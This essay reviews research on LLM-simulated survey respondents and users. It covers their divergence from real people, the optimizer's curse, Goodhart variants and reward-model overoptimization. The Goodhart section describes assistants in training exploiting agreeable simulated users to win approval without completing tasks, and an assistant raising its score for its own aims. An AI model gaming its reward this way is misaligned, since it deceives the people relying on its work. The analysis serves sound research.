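One problem was that simulated people acted on their beliefs far more consistently than real people do. Among the human participants, belief in climate change and pro-environmental action had a correlation of only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations it was 0.39, and asking the model to reason step by step raised it to 0.75. A message that changed simulated people's beliefs therefore also changed their behaviour, but in the human data the interventions that changed belief most were not the ones that changed action most.

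Li and Ji used small, cheap models that are now out of date, and the size of these errors may not carry over to current ones. But more capable models have made a related mistake in the opposite direction. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, on a study about allocating scarce kidneys. One patient had a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet, and the other did not. People and models gave nearly the same ratings of the first patient's responsibility for the behaviour, averaging 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models overwhelmingly chose to decide at random. Extended reasoning, if anything, strengthened this tendency.

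The link between the agents' judgments and their actions was too strong in one study and nearly absent in the other, so no single correction would fix both. A health service that tested an allocation rule on such agents would find that they agreed fully with the public about blame, but it could still badly misjudge how the public would react to the rule.

### Agents that are easy to persuade

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, tested the same attempts at persuasion on real and simulated people. They recruited about 1,200 American adults, created a simulated participant with the traits of each one, and added 1,200 simulated participants with invented profiles. All participants either read a short text about climate change and plastic or had a five-round conversation with a chatbot. Some chatbots first asked about the participant. Each text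 or chatbot used one of four strategies, such as making moral appeals or inviting people to imagine their future selves.

One questionnaire, filled in before and after, measured how much participants valued sustainable consumption. The original scale ran from 1 to 7, and the researchers rescaled it so that the top was 1.

| Participants | Change in the rescaled score | Human change as a share of it |
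|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.0165 | 100% |
| Simulated, with real people's traits | 0.1387 | 12% |
| Synthetic, with invented profiles | 0.2463 | 7% |

On the original scale, real people moved by about a tenth of a point and synthetic people by a point and a half or more. This overestimate is far larger than the doubling in the archive of survey experiments. The comparison isn't exact, because this study measured change from before to after and had no group that saw nothing, so some of the human change might have happened anyway.

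The agents also changed their answers about behavior that the intervention could not have affected. One questionnaire item asked how much single-use plastic people used, which a few minutes of conversation can't alter. Real people's answers did not change, but the simulated and synthetic participants' scores fell by about 0.21 and 0.17. The researchers attribute this to a possible bias toward socially desirable answers. After reading an appeal about plastic, the agents seem to give the answer expected of a persuaded person.

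The researchers also did some optimization, using 15,000 simulated interactions to choose which four of seven strategies to test on people. Almost none of the four made a reliable difference in people. Nobody tested the three rejected strategies on people, so we don't know whether any of them would have worked better. For several outcomes, strategies that had larger effects on simulated participants tended to have smaller effects on people. This is only weak evidence that the simulation ranked the strategies badly, because there were just four of them and their effects on people were close to zero.

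In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results with newer models. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Each person read three Reddit comments on a topic, then gave their view again on a five-point scale. Six models simulated each participant individually, using the same comments and the participant's demographic details, personality scores and real starting view.

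Under those conditions, five of the six models showed no systematic lean in either direction, but their predictions of individuals' final views were still off by 0.64 to 0.82 points on average. When the models had to generate the starting views too, all six failed. The personas did not make up for the lack of people's actual starting views, and removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference.

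This success is limited because people often kept the view they started with, so a model given that view can often be right by repeating it. The models changed their simulated views more often than people did, but in smaller steps. A campaign could survey its audience to supply real starting views, but only for the first message. In a simulation with several rounds, each round after the first starts from views the model generated in the previous one, and Pohl and colleagues warn that the errors may accumulate.

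The most relevant result for choosing messages comes from asking participants and models to rank the three comments by how convincing they were. For every model, the agreement between each person and the matching simulation was close to zero. Some of this is because people disagreed with one another, so no single ranking could match them all. But the models tended to favour the same comments whichever persona they were given, so the simulated people agreed with one another much more than the real participants did.

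### What a changed price implies

In a real experiment, random assignment keeps everything except the treatment the same, on average, across the groups. A simulation doesn't guarantee this, because a prompt leaves most of the situation unstated, and the model may fill in the rest differently when the experimenter changes one word.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, used a demand curve, which plots how many people buy a product at each price, to demonstrate the problem. They told a model that it was a customer in a grocery store, gave it a product and a price, and asked whether it would buy the product. They varied the price, averaged the answers over 40 products and compared the resulting curve with one from human respondents.

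In the text that a model learns from, a high price for one brand usually goes with high prices for its competitors, or with an expensive shop. A model that has learned this association may treat a higher price as evidence about the whole market. That is reasonable when predicting what else tends to be true when juice costs $5, but it is a mistake when predicting what would happen if one shop raised the price of one juice and changed nothing else. Economists call this problem *endogeneity*, and the unstated things that move with the price are *confounders*.

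Some invented numbers show the damage. Suppose that 60 of every 100 shoppers would buy a carton of orange juice at $3, and 20 would buy it at $5 if the other brands stayed at $3. Told that the carton costs $5, the model generates answers that fit a shop where every brand costs about $5, and 45 simulated shoppers buy. The simulated change in sales is then

−40 (the price itself) + 25 (the inferred rise in other prices) = −15.

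A shop that optimized its price using these answers would expect to earn $225 from every 100 shoppers at $5 and $180 at $3. It would therefore raise the price to $5, but would actually earn only $100 from every 100 shoppers.

The experimenter can remove that confounder by stating the other brands' prices in the prompt, but the ones nobody thought of remain. Public policy questions have many confounders. A congestion charge of £15 instead of £5 suggests a bigger city, worse traffic and perhaps a council that has already persuaded residents to accept the charge. Simulated residents might object less to the higher charge than real ones would, because the model is simulating people who live where such charges are normal.

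Small changes in wording can matter in the same way. In Pohl and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw the statement that everyone should receive a basic income, and others saw its opposite. After reading the comments, real people's support fell by similar amounts under both wordings, 0.43 and 0.36 points. Among the agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, it fell by 0.54 points under the first wording and 0.05 under the second. Whatever the cause, anyone using these agents to search for the best wording would have mistaken that gap for a real effect.

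### Can a good forecast replace an experiment?

The position paper *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* (2026) accepts that GPT-4 predicted the results of the survey experiments well, but argues that this does not justify replacing experiments on people.

1. Simulated treatment effects correlate strongly with real ones, including in studies that came out after the model's training data ended.
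2. This answers the question of whether the outputs match the outcomes. To stand in for an experiment, a simulation must also identify the social process that produced those outcomes.
3. At least three mechanisms could produce the same simulated result. The model may retrieve patterns from its training text, it may play the part that the prompt suggests, or something new may emerge as agents interact.
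4. A match with human data does not reveal which of these, or which mixture, was at work.
5. Predictive fit alone therefore cannot license replacing respondents or experiments.

The third and fourth premises are hard to dispute. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) makes the same point about simulated societies, where seeing a familiar pattern does not show which rule produced it. It recommends intervening on the suspected mechanism and checking that the effect persists when the model or wording changes.

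The argument depends mainly on the second premise. How GPT-4 makes its forecasts matters because it determines where they will stop working, even if someone choosing between leaflets may feel no need to know why voters respond as they do. If GPT-4 did well by retrieving patterns, its success may not extend to a policy without precedent. The unpublished studies do not settle whether it did, because their results were new to the model but the experiments may have closely resembled many earlier ones.

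The paper's conclusion is also narrower than its title suggests. It lets researchers use simulations to generate hypotheses and forecasts, but says they should state and test their assumptions if they present simulations as evidence. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) similarly calls for auditing mechanisms by default and treats overall correlation with human data as insufficient. Neither paper rules out using a simulator to draw up a shortlist.

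### When the right order is enough

Someone choosing a message can argue that a simulator only has to rank the options correctly, because they want the best one available, not a substitute for an experiment. Bickley describes GPT-4 as often good at ranking treatments but unreliable at predicting how large the differences between them would be. Ashokkumar and colleagues examined selecting interventions as one possible use of their method, and found that combining the model's forecasts with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

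The reply works just as well for people with bad intentions. The same team tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's willingness to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose among existing ones.

How much the reply is worth depends on the kind of error. Write the simulated effect of message c as τ(c) + e(c), where e(c) is the simulator's error. If message a is really better than message b, the simulator puts them in the right order only when

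e(b) − e(a) < τ(a) − τ(b).

A simulation can lead to choosing the wrong message when its error varies from message to message by more than the messages' real effects differ. An error that adds five points to every message or doubles every effect does no harm, because the messages stay in the same order.

Li and Ji's results contain errors of this kind. GPT-4o-mini overstated the effect on belief by about 10 points for interventions that asked people to imagine a situation, such as their own future, and by about 3 points for those that appealed to group norms. With those average errors, an appeal to norms would have to be nearly 7 points better in reality to look equally effective in the simulation. That is a large difference, given that whole conversations had almost no effect on people in Doudkin and colleagues' study. When the real differences are small, choosing the wrong intervention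 does little harm unless it backfires.

A simulator may be worse at choosing between a campaign's slogans than the high correlation in the archive suggests. The archive's 70 experiments covered many subjects and some treatments were much stronger than others, whereas a campaign's slogans are all about the same thing and tend to resemble one another. Suppose the simulator's errors are random and independent of the real effects, and both follow a bell curve. A correlation of 0.85 then means that the simulator picks the better of two treatments from the archive about 82% of the time. If the standard deviation of the slogans' real effects is only a quarter as large and the errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.37 and the simulator picks the better slogan 62% of the time. The lower correlations in the megastudies are consistent with this explanation, though other differences between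 the studies could also account for them.

So the reply holds only if the errors don't change the ranking of the candidates actually searched. Past experiments can't establish that for a new batch of slogans, and a large search tends to pick slogans with a large error e(c).

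## Why optimization enlarges a simulator's errors

The slogan that scores best in a simulator tends to be overrated, even if the simulator doesn't favor particular phrases, such as "hard-working families". If the simulator's errors average zero across slogans, the score of a slogan picked at random is a fair estimate of how real voters would respond. But the winner's score tends to be too high, because overrated slogans are more likely to win. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

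Something similar happens in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million, according to a review cited in *Decision System Engineering* (2026).

### How far the winner falls short

As before, write a candidate's simulated value as its true value plus an error, S = H + e. Suppose that H and e are independent and that both follow bell curves centred on zero. The expected true value of a candidate with score S is then

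S × Var(H) / (Var(H) + Var(e)),

where Var is the variance across candidates, the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 1 for true value and 2 for the error, the fraction is 1/(1 + 4), so on average only a fifth of any score is real.

The scores have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates therefore scores about 2.51 × 2.24 = 5.6 on average, and its true value averages a fifth of that, about 1.1.

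| Candidates compared | Winner's simulated value | Winner's true value | True value of the best candidate in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 10,000 more than doubles the winner's true value, but the amount by which the simulator overestimates that value also grows, from 2.7 to 6.9.

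A campaign that knew both variances could divide every score by five and get an unbiased forecast, though the same slogan would still win. Because such errors can be corrected this way, *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that they are the easiest kind to deal with. But the campaign would have to test some slogans on real people to learn how large the errors are.

The optimizer's curse is worst when the options are nearly equal, as a campaign's slogans often are. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. If their true values are one unit apart, the average excess is 0.54 and the best option wins 73% of the time. At three units apart, the excess is almost zero.

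*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in a loop much like the one that tunes a slogan. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its instructions for a task, such as solving maths problems, and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. The final score exceeded the model's accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. After the first round, most of the new versions made the model worse.

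### When a higher score means a worse result

In the calculation above, a harder search never lowers the expected true value. That changes if the simulator's error grows in the direction of the search. Let x measure how reassuring a leaflet about the congestion charge is, and suppose that

S = x and H = x − 0.15x².

Real residents like some reassurance, but beyond a point they suspect the council is hiding something. Simulated residents keep giving higher ratings as reassurance increases. True value peaks at 1.7 when x, the amount of reassurance, is about 3.3, so a council that stopped at 3 would have done well. True value returns to zero near 6.7 and reaches −5 at x = 10, where the simulated value is 10.

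A test on ordinary leaflets would not warn the council. If those leaflets all have x between 0 and 1, the simulator is never off by more than 0.15. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that if the error is at most ε for every candidate, the winner can be at most 2ε worse than the best one available, because the simulator overrates the winner by at most ε and underrates the best one by at most ε. With ε = 0.15, the council's choice could be at most 0.3 worse than the best leaflet. But the guarantee holds only if the bound applies to every leaflet the search can reach, and at x = 10 the error is 15.

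### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can stop it from tracking the goal.

The optimizer's curse is also called *regressional* Goodhart. Unless a measure is exact, selecting for a high score also selects for upward error. The winning slogan in the first example is decent, but error also raised its score.

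The reassuring leaflet is a case of *extremal* Goodhart, in which the search moves to candidates unlike those on which the measure worked. The simulator may have learned too simple a rule, such as "more reassurance is better", or real people may start to respond differently past some threshold. Extremal errors are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because evidence from ordinary candidates is a poor guide to extreme ones.

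*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with success but does not cause it. Policies that follow a long public consultation may be popular because the council used the consultation to fix what residents disliked. A simulator could learn from this to favour any policy whose description mentions "extensive consultation". A search would then add the phrase, or the council might hold a token consultation, without improving the policy itself. The confounded juice price in the previous section shows how a simulator can learn this kind of mistake.

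The *adversarial* kind requires a second party with its own aims. A council might pay a consultant for each point of simulated support, who could then look for wordings that exploit the model's quirks. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A lobby group that knew which model a ministry used could also tailor its messages to that model, without being paid to raise the score.

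An AI assistant in training can fall under more than one category. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users may agree with an assistant's errors, and that training can exploit this to win approval without completing the task. Ordinary trial and error is enough to produce this behavior. The behavior would become adversarial if the assistant had figured out how it was scored and raised its score for a purpose of its own.

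The different kinds of error call for different responses. Dividing scores by five corrects regressional error, but the reassuring leaflet still ranks first. Stopping the search early protects against extreme versions of the leaflet, but even a limited search can select the phrase about consultation.

### Rare but very large errors

The bell curve in the first example makes huge errors extremely unlikely. Suppose instead that one slogan in 1,000 contains an accident of wording that adds 50 to its simulated value and nothing to its true value. A campaign that tests ten slogans will almost certainly find none of these. A campaign that tests 10,000 will find about ten, and one of them will win. Since the winner is only the best-scoring of about ten slogans, its true value is about 0.7, the same as if the campaign had tested only ten. Without the accidents, the winner among 10,000 would have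 had a true value of 1.7.

If a simulator's errors vary in size with no upper limit, the whole gain from selecting high-scoring candidates can disappear. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this for *heavy-tailed* errors, whose extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. If the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails than it does, then as the required score rises, the average true value of the candidates that reach it falls back to that of unselected candidates. A very high score then almost always comes from one enormous error. If the errors are independent but have light enough tails, and true value has no ceiling, selection keeps producing better candidates indefinitely.

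El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. For errors with thick tails they offer a rough limit on how selective to be. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal, one should not keep a smaller share of the candidates than

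√(1/ρ² − 1).

With a correlation of 0.9, it is safe to narrow the candidates to about the top half. Narrowing them safely to the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. By the same rule, GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 on the archive of survey experiments would justify discarding only the worst 38% of messages.

That is much too strict if the errors are light-tailed, as they may be. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score answers for quality, and the scores looked light-tailed. Simulated approval also can't exceed 100%, which limits the size of any error. But real differences between slogans are often only a point or two, so an accident of wording that lifts a slogan's simulated approval from 50% to 100% would far outweigh them. If several slogans reached 100%, the choice between them would be arbitrary.

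### Measuring the rise and fall

The best-known measurements of this pattern come from training AI assistants. Developers often train an assistant to score highly on a *reward model*, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. The reward model is a simplified simulation of the public that gives each answer a single score.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how true value changes as developers optimize harder against such a model. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in their place. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" models on most of those labels. Next, they optimized answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold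 model. In *best-of-n* optimization, a language model generated n answers and the researchers kept the one that the proxy rated highest. In reinforcement learning, they adjusted the language model to make answers that the proxy rated highly more likely.

To measure optimization pressure, they used the *KL divergence* (or KL distance), which describes how far the tuned system's answers have moved from those of the original. It is the average, over the tuned system's answers, of

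ln(probability under the tuned system / probability under the original).

If a tuned system always gives an answer that the original gave once in 1,000 attempts, the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. For best-of-n sampling, the formula is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 for the best of 10 and 8.2 for the best of 10,000. Each extra unit of divergence requires sampling almost three times as many answers.

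As pressure increased, the proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

With α = 1 and β = 0.15, the first formula gives the reassuring leaflet's curve. The researchers chose that formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it later predicted the results up to 60,000.

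Independent errors that follow a bell curve cannot explain a fall, as the first worked example shows. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were better throughout a reward model's training data, the model might keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. The problem was smaller for larger proxies and for those trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

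KL divergence is an imperfect measure of optimization pressure because the same value can reflect different amounts of it under different methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect. Penalizing KL divergence during training worked much like stopping early and did not improve the trade-off. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can manipulate the proxy, which they thought their own models were too weak to do.

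Later work found the same pattern even in methods that train an assistant directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much pressure a given amount of data can support. In their model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

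√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K passes ln M, more pressure cannot raise that ceiling and may lower true value. More data raises the ceiling very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about a third, if every comparison is relevant to every question. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies fitted the predicted dependence on data closely.

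In this work and Gao and colleagues' experiments, a model stood in for people. The curves show what happens when one model imperfectly imitates another, and they leave out any difference between what people choose and what is good for them. They are strong evidence that the rise and fall is a general risk, but a campaign or council can't use them to locate its own peak. The next section covers studies that tested tuned systems on real people.

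Optimization can also damage the simulator before anyone uses it. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) cites work in which simulators trained to score well with an automated judge of realism became less likely to produce the replies people had actually given.

### Why more agents do not help much

Under the earlier formula for a simulated average, adding agents to a simulated poll reduces only the error that comes from the spread of their answers, s, not the error they share, b. In a search, b covers only errors that differ between candidates.

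With b = 2 and s = 10, 100 agents give an error variance of 2² + 10²/100 = 5. Using 10,000 agents lowers it only to 4.01. In the first worked example, that hundredfold increase in agents would raise the true value of the best of 10,000 candidates from about 1.6 to 1.7. Halving the shared error and keeping 100 agents would raise it to 2.2.

The agents share errors because one model generates all their answers, whatever the persona. Adding agents doesn't remove these errors, since the new agents also come from the simulator rather than from the public. In Hu and Tang's loop, by contrast, adding test questions removed most of the overstatement, because the questions came from the same source as those in the final check.

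Large simulated samples produce misleadingly narrow margins of error. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) proposes avoiding this by limiting the number of simulated answers. The limit indicates roughly how many real respondents the model is worth.

Different models can also share errors. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four models from two families on questions about social attitudes and values. In all four models' answers, demographic identity predicted opinion much better than it does among real people, and using a more capable model did not fix this. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers share a tendency to be polite, volunteer all the relevant details and put up with the assistant's mistakes. Assistants completed up to 77.8% of tasks with them, compared with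 63.6% with people. Averaging results from several models would therefore remove only some of the error.

Robotics has a name for the same problem. Engineers often train robots in a physics simulator, and Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how training exploits its mistakes to achieve gains that exist only in simulation. A robot that then acts the same way in the real world can damage itself. They define the *simulation optimization bias* as

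E[max Ĵ] − max J,

where J is the true expected performance of a way of behaving, Ĵ is an estimate of it from a limited number of simulated worlds, and E is the average over such sets of worlds. The bias is never negative, even when the estimates are right on average for each behaviour. This is the optimizer's curse again.

Roboticists commonly respond by training in many versions of the simulator, with different masses, friction and delays, so that behaviour that depends on one version's errors earns less reward. Giving a language model thousands of personas varies the simulated people but not the system that simulates them. A closer equivalent would be to vary the model, the prompt and the assumptions about the population, though even that might not be enough. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes four-legged robots for which random variation alone failed. Their engineers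 first had to model the motors more accurately.

### Real polls are proxies too

Defenders of simulation can object that tests on real people have the same problems. A focus group is a handful of people in an artificial setting, and a poll records what respondents say, which may differ from what they do. Choosing the best of several messages by poll is also subject to the optimizer's curse. The curse is common enough in real experiments that Mudd and colleagues developed a correction for it and evaluated it at Meta (*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, 2026).

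The objection is right about the principle, but testing on a biased simulator can even lead to a better choice than testing on real people. In an invented example, the real effects of possible slogans have a standard deviation of two points of support, and all errors follow bell curves. A campaign could test five slogans on 400 real people each, with a sampling error of about 2.5 points, or 5,000 slogans on simulated voters, with an error of 6 points that the simulated voters share.

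| | Poll of real people | Simulated voters |
|---|---|---|
| Slogans compared | 5 | 5,000 |
| Winner's apparent advantage over an average slogan | 3.7 points | 23 points |
| Winner's real advantage | 1.5 points | 2.3 points |

The simulation exaggerates greatly but still finds a better slogan than the poll does, because it can test many more. The poll would do better only if the simulator's shared error exceeded about 10 points. Errors of about that size are possible. Li and Ji's models missed the effects of climate messages by about nine points on average, although part of that error was common to all the messages and would cancel when the messages are compared.

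The bell curves, however, are a generous assumption. Five slogans by a human copywriter will probably resemble slogans that people have seen before, but five thousand that a machine has generated, scored and revised over many rounds may not. A larger search is also more likely to find a rare wording that the simulator misjudges. Simulation is useful because queries are cheap enough to test so many slogans, but testing that many also leads the search to slogans for which the simulator is least reliable.

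A small poll and a simulation also differ in what happens when someone retests the winning slogan. Most of a small poll's error comes from which people happened to answer, so it changes from one sample to the next. Asking 400 new people would, on average, correct the slogan's inflated score, but asking 10,000 new agents would reproduce it because they share the same error. This is also why a few real respondents can give a more accurate estimate than any number of agents, as with Peng and colleagues' twins. *Synthetic social data* (2025) reports a similar result for six models on the World Values Survey, where a sample of 16 people came closer to the human average than the simulated answers did in more than 86% of comparisons.

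Polls also have shared errors, such as the lean toward Republicans in 2026. This kind of lean usually affects all the slogans in a test about equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. It would distort the choice of slogan only if people who answer polls preferred different slogans from people who don't, for instance because poll respondents follow politics more closely.

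## Systems tuned on simulated people and then tested on real ones

Few studies have tuned something on simulated people and then tested it on real ones. Most tuned AI assistants, one tuned written explanations, another tuned advertisements, and none tuned a public policy.

### One assistant, two practice partners

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled test, reported in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B, against different user simulators, keeping the training method and the scoring the same. Every simulator in the main comparison used the same 14-billion-parameter model. The role-playing simulator was this model prompted to act as a human user who starts with vague requests, avoids effort and sometimes makes mistakes. The fine-tuned simulator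 was this model trained on the users' side of about 269,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with OpenAI models.

In each practice conversation, the simulator had a short summary of what the user wanted, such as a more concise version of a text. The assistant did not see this summary and had to infer the aim from the user's messages, over at most five exchanges. Two other language models then scored the conversation for helpfulness from 0 to 10, and training made high-scoring behavior more likely. Each copy of the assistant went through roughly 100,000 conversations. The simulated users never gave ratings, so the experiment tested whether they were realistic enough to practise on, but not whether their approval would be a good training signal.

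Next, 283 people wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two unnamed assistants side by side. They chose the better reply at each of at least five turns, and the conversation continued from that reply.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the role-playing simulator vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
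| Trained on the fine-tuned simulator vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator vs. role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training on the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's average score in conversations with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but real people split almost evenly between this assistant and the untrained one. The study detected no improvement with real people, although the interval is consistent with a small gain or a small loss.

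The fine-tuned simulator produced a modest gain. People often described the assistant trained on it as personal and natural, and sometimes as long-winded. They liked how thorough the assistant trained on role-play was, but found it stiff and thought it used too many bullet points.

Suh and colleagues built three role-playing simulators, but their human study covered only the plainest. That simulator invented the user's opening message, whereas the fine-tuned simulator began every conversation with a real one. The two assistants' training therefore differed in more than whether the simulator had learned from human data.

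### How simulated users differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that simulated users are too polite, forthcoming and forgiving, which is a likely reason for the failed transfer. In that study, 451 people played customers in 165 airline and retail service tasks, with the same AI agent that 31 simulators dealt with. The table compares the people's messages with those of one popular simulator, GPT-4o.

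| Share of messages that | GPT-4o | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| are polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| switch to a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address, order number and purchase date, while a real one would just ask for help with a return. When something went wrong, real people were more likely to blame the agent, while simulated ones tended to politely suggest trying something else. Simulated customers are also slow to leave. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), 75% of them were still deliberating after a sales pitch, compared with 45% of real customers.

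An assistant that trains with such users gets little practice at asking for missing details or winning back an annoyed user. Suh and colleagues' role-playing simulators had a similar fault. They almost never ended a conversation, while the fine-tuned simulator usually stopped where the real person had.

The Sim2Real study combines its measurements in a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six scores. Four of them compare behavior: style, sharing of information, requests for clarification and reactions to errors. For each behavior, with M as the simulator's rate and H as the human rate, the score is

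100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers at each level of difficulty, and the last compares the ratings those customers gave the agent. Groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

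When simulating customers, GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall rating was too high by 18%. These errors matter most to anyone who wants to optimize for simulated approval, because an agent trained on those ratings would start with a score that real customers would not give.

The index also complicates the case for fine-tuning. Four of the 31 simulators had been fine-tuned by other teams to act like users or to sound human, and they scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below most of the general models. One of them, UserLM-8B, was trained on WildChat, like Suh and colleagues' simulator, yet it sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. The study attributes these models' low scores partly to trouble following complicated instructions about the customer they were supposed to play.

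Training on human data seems to help when the data come from the kind of conversation the simulator will have to imitate. A simulator trained on people's chats with an assistant may be no use for predicting how residents would react to a congestion charge. The index has weaknesses, since it relies heavily on matching words and the people in the study were also playing a part. Nobody has yet shown that a high index leads to better assistants, so where the index conflicts with Suh and colleagues' test on people, the test is more informative about training.

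### Better personas and larger models

To compare all their simulators, Suh and colleagues used WildBench, a set of 1,024 conversations with real users that they had kept out of training. The assistant writes the final reply in each conversation, and three language models, rather than people, check it against about 11 requirements written for that conversation.

| What the assistant trained on | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
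|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 51.1% | |
| Role-playing, invented opening message | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing, real opening message and varied personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Real conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

The personas included an impatient user, a careless typist and a user who wandered off topic. Together with real opening messages, they closed about half of the gap between the plainest role-playing simulator and the fine-tuned one, so the human study probably understates how well careful role-playing works. The simulators ranked in the same order when the researchers repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant.

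The Sim2Real researchers tried to write a better persona for GPT-5-mini, based on the differences they had found between simulated and real customers. When they tested it on 50 tasks, some behaviors moved closer to those of real customers, but others moved further away, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Larger role-playing models did not clearly help either. When Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind their best role-playing simulator with a newer one of 32 billion parameters, the assistant met 59.2% of the requirements instead of 57.7%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, it met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. They argue that a more capable role-playing model writes more fluently but no more like a user, while a larger fine-tuned model learns more of what users do. These models are small by current standards,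 but the Sim2Real study tested much more capable ones and, outside the GPT series, also found no reliable link between general ability and resemblance to people.

The last row of the table weakens the general case for simulation. In training, that assistant wrote only the next reply at various points in real conversations, and the judges scored each reply. It did about as well as the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench favors this method because the test has the same form as the training, and in full conversations with simulated users the simulator-trained assistant scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. Still, a team with enough real conversations to build a good simulator could get most of the benefit without one.

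### Testing on an unfamiliar simulator

Testing a tuned system on simulators that were not used to tune it is cheaper than running a human study. Suh and colleagues paired every assistant with every simulator, including a second fine-tuned one that they built from other WildChat conversations and held back for testing. The scores below are out of 100.

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained | Trained on role-playing | Trained on the fine-tuned simulator |
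|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, invented opening message | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only on the role-playing simulator would have judged the two trained assistants equal. On the unfamiliar simulator, their scores were almost ten points apart, and the same assistant came out ahead as in tests with real people. In a related comparison, which included an assistant trained on one of the better role-playing simulators, the gap widened as conversations grew longer. This suggests that small weaknesses accumulate when the user stops being cooperative.

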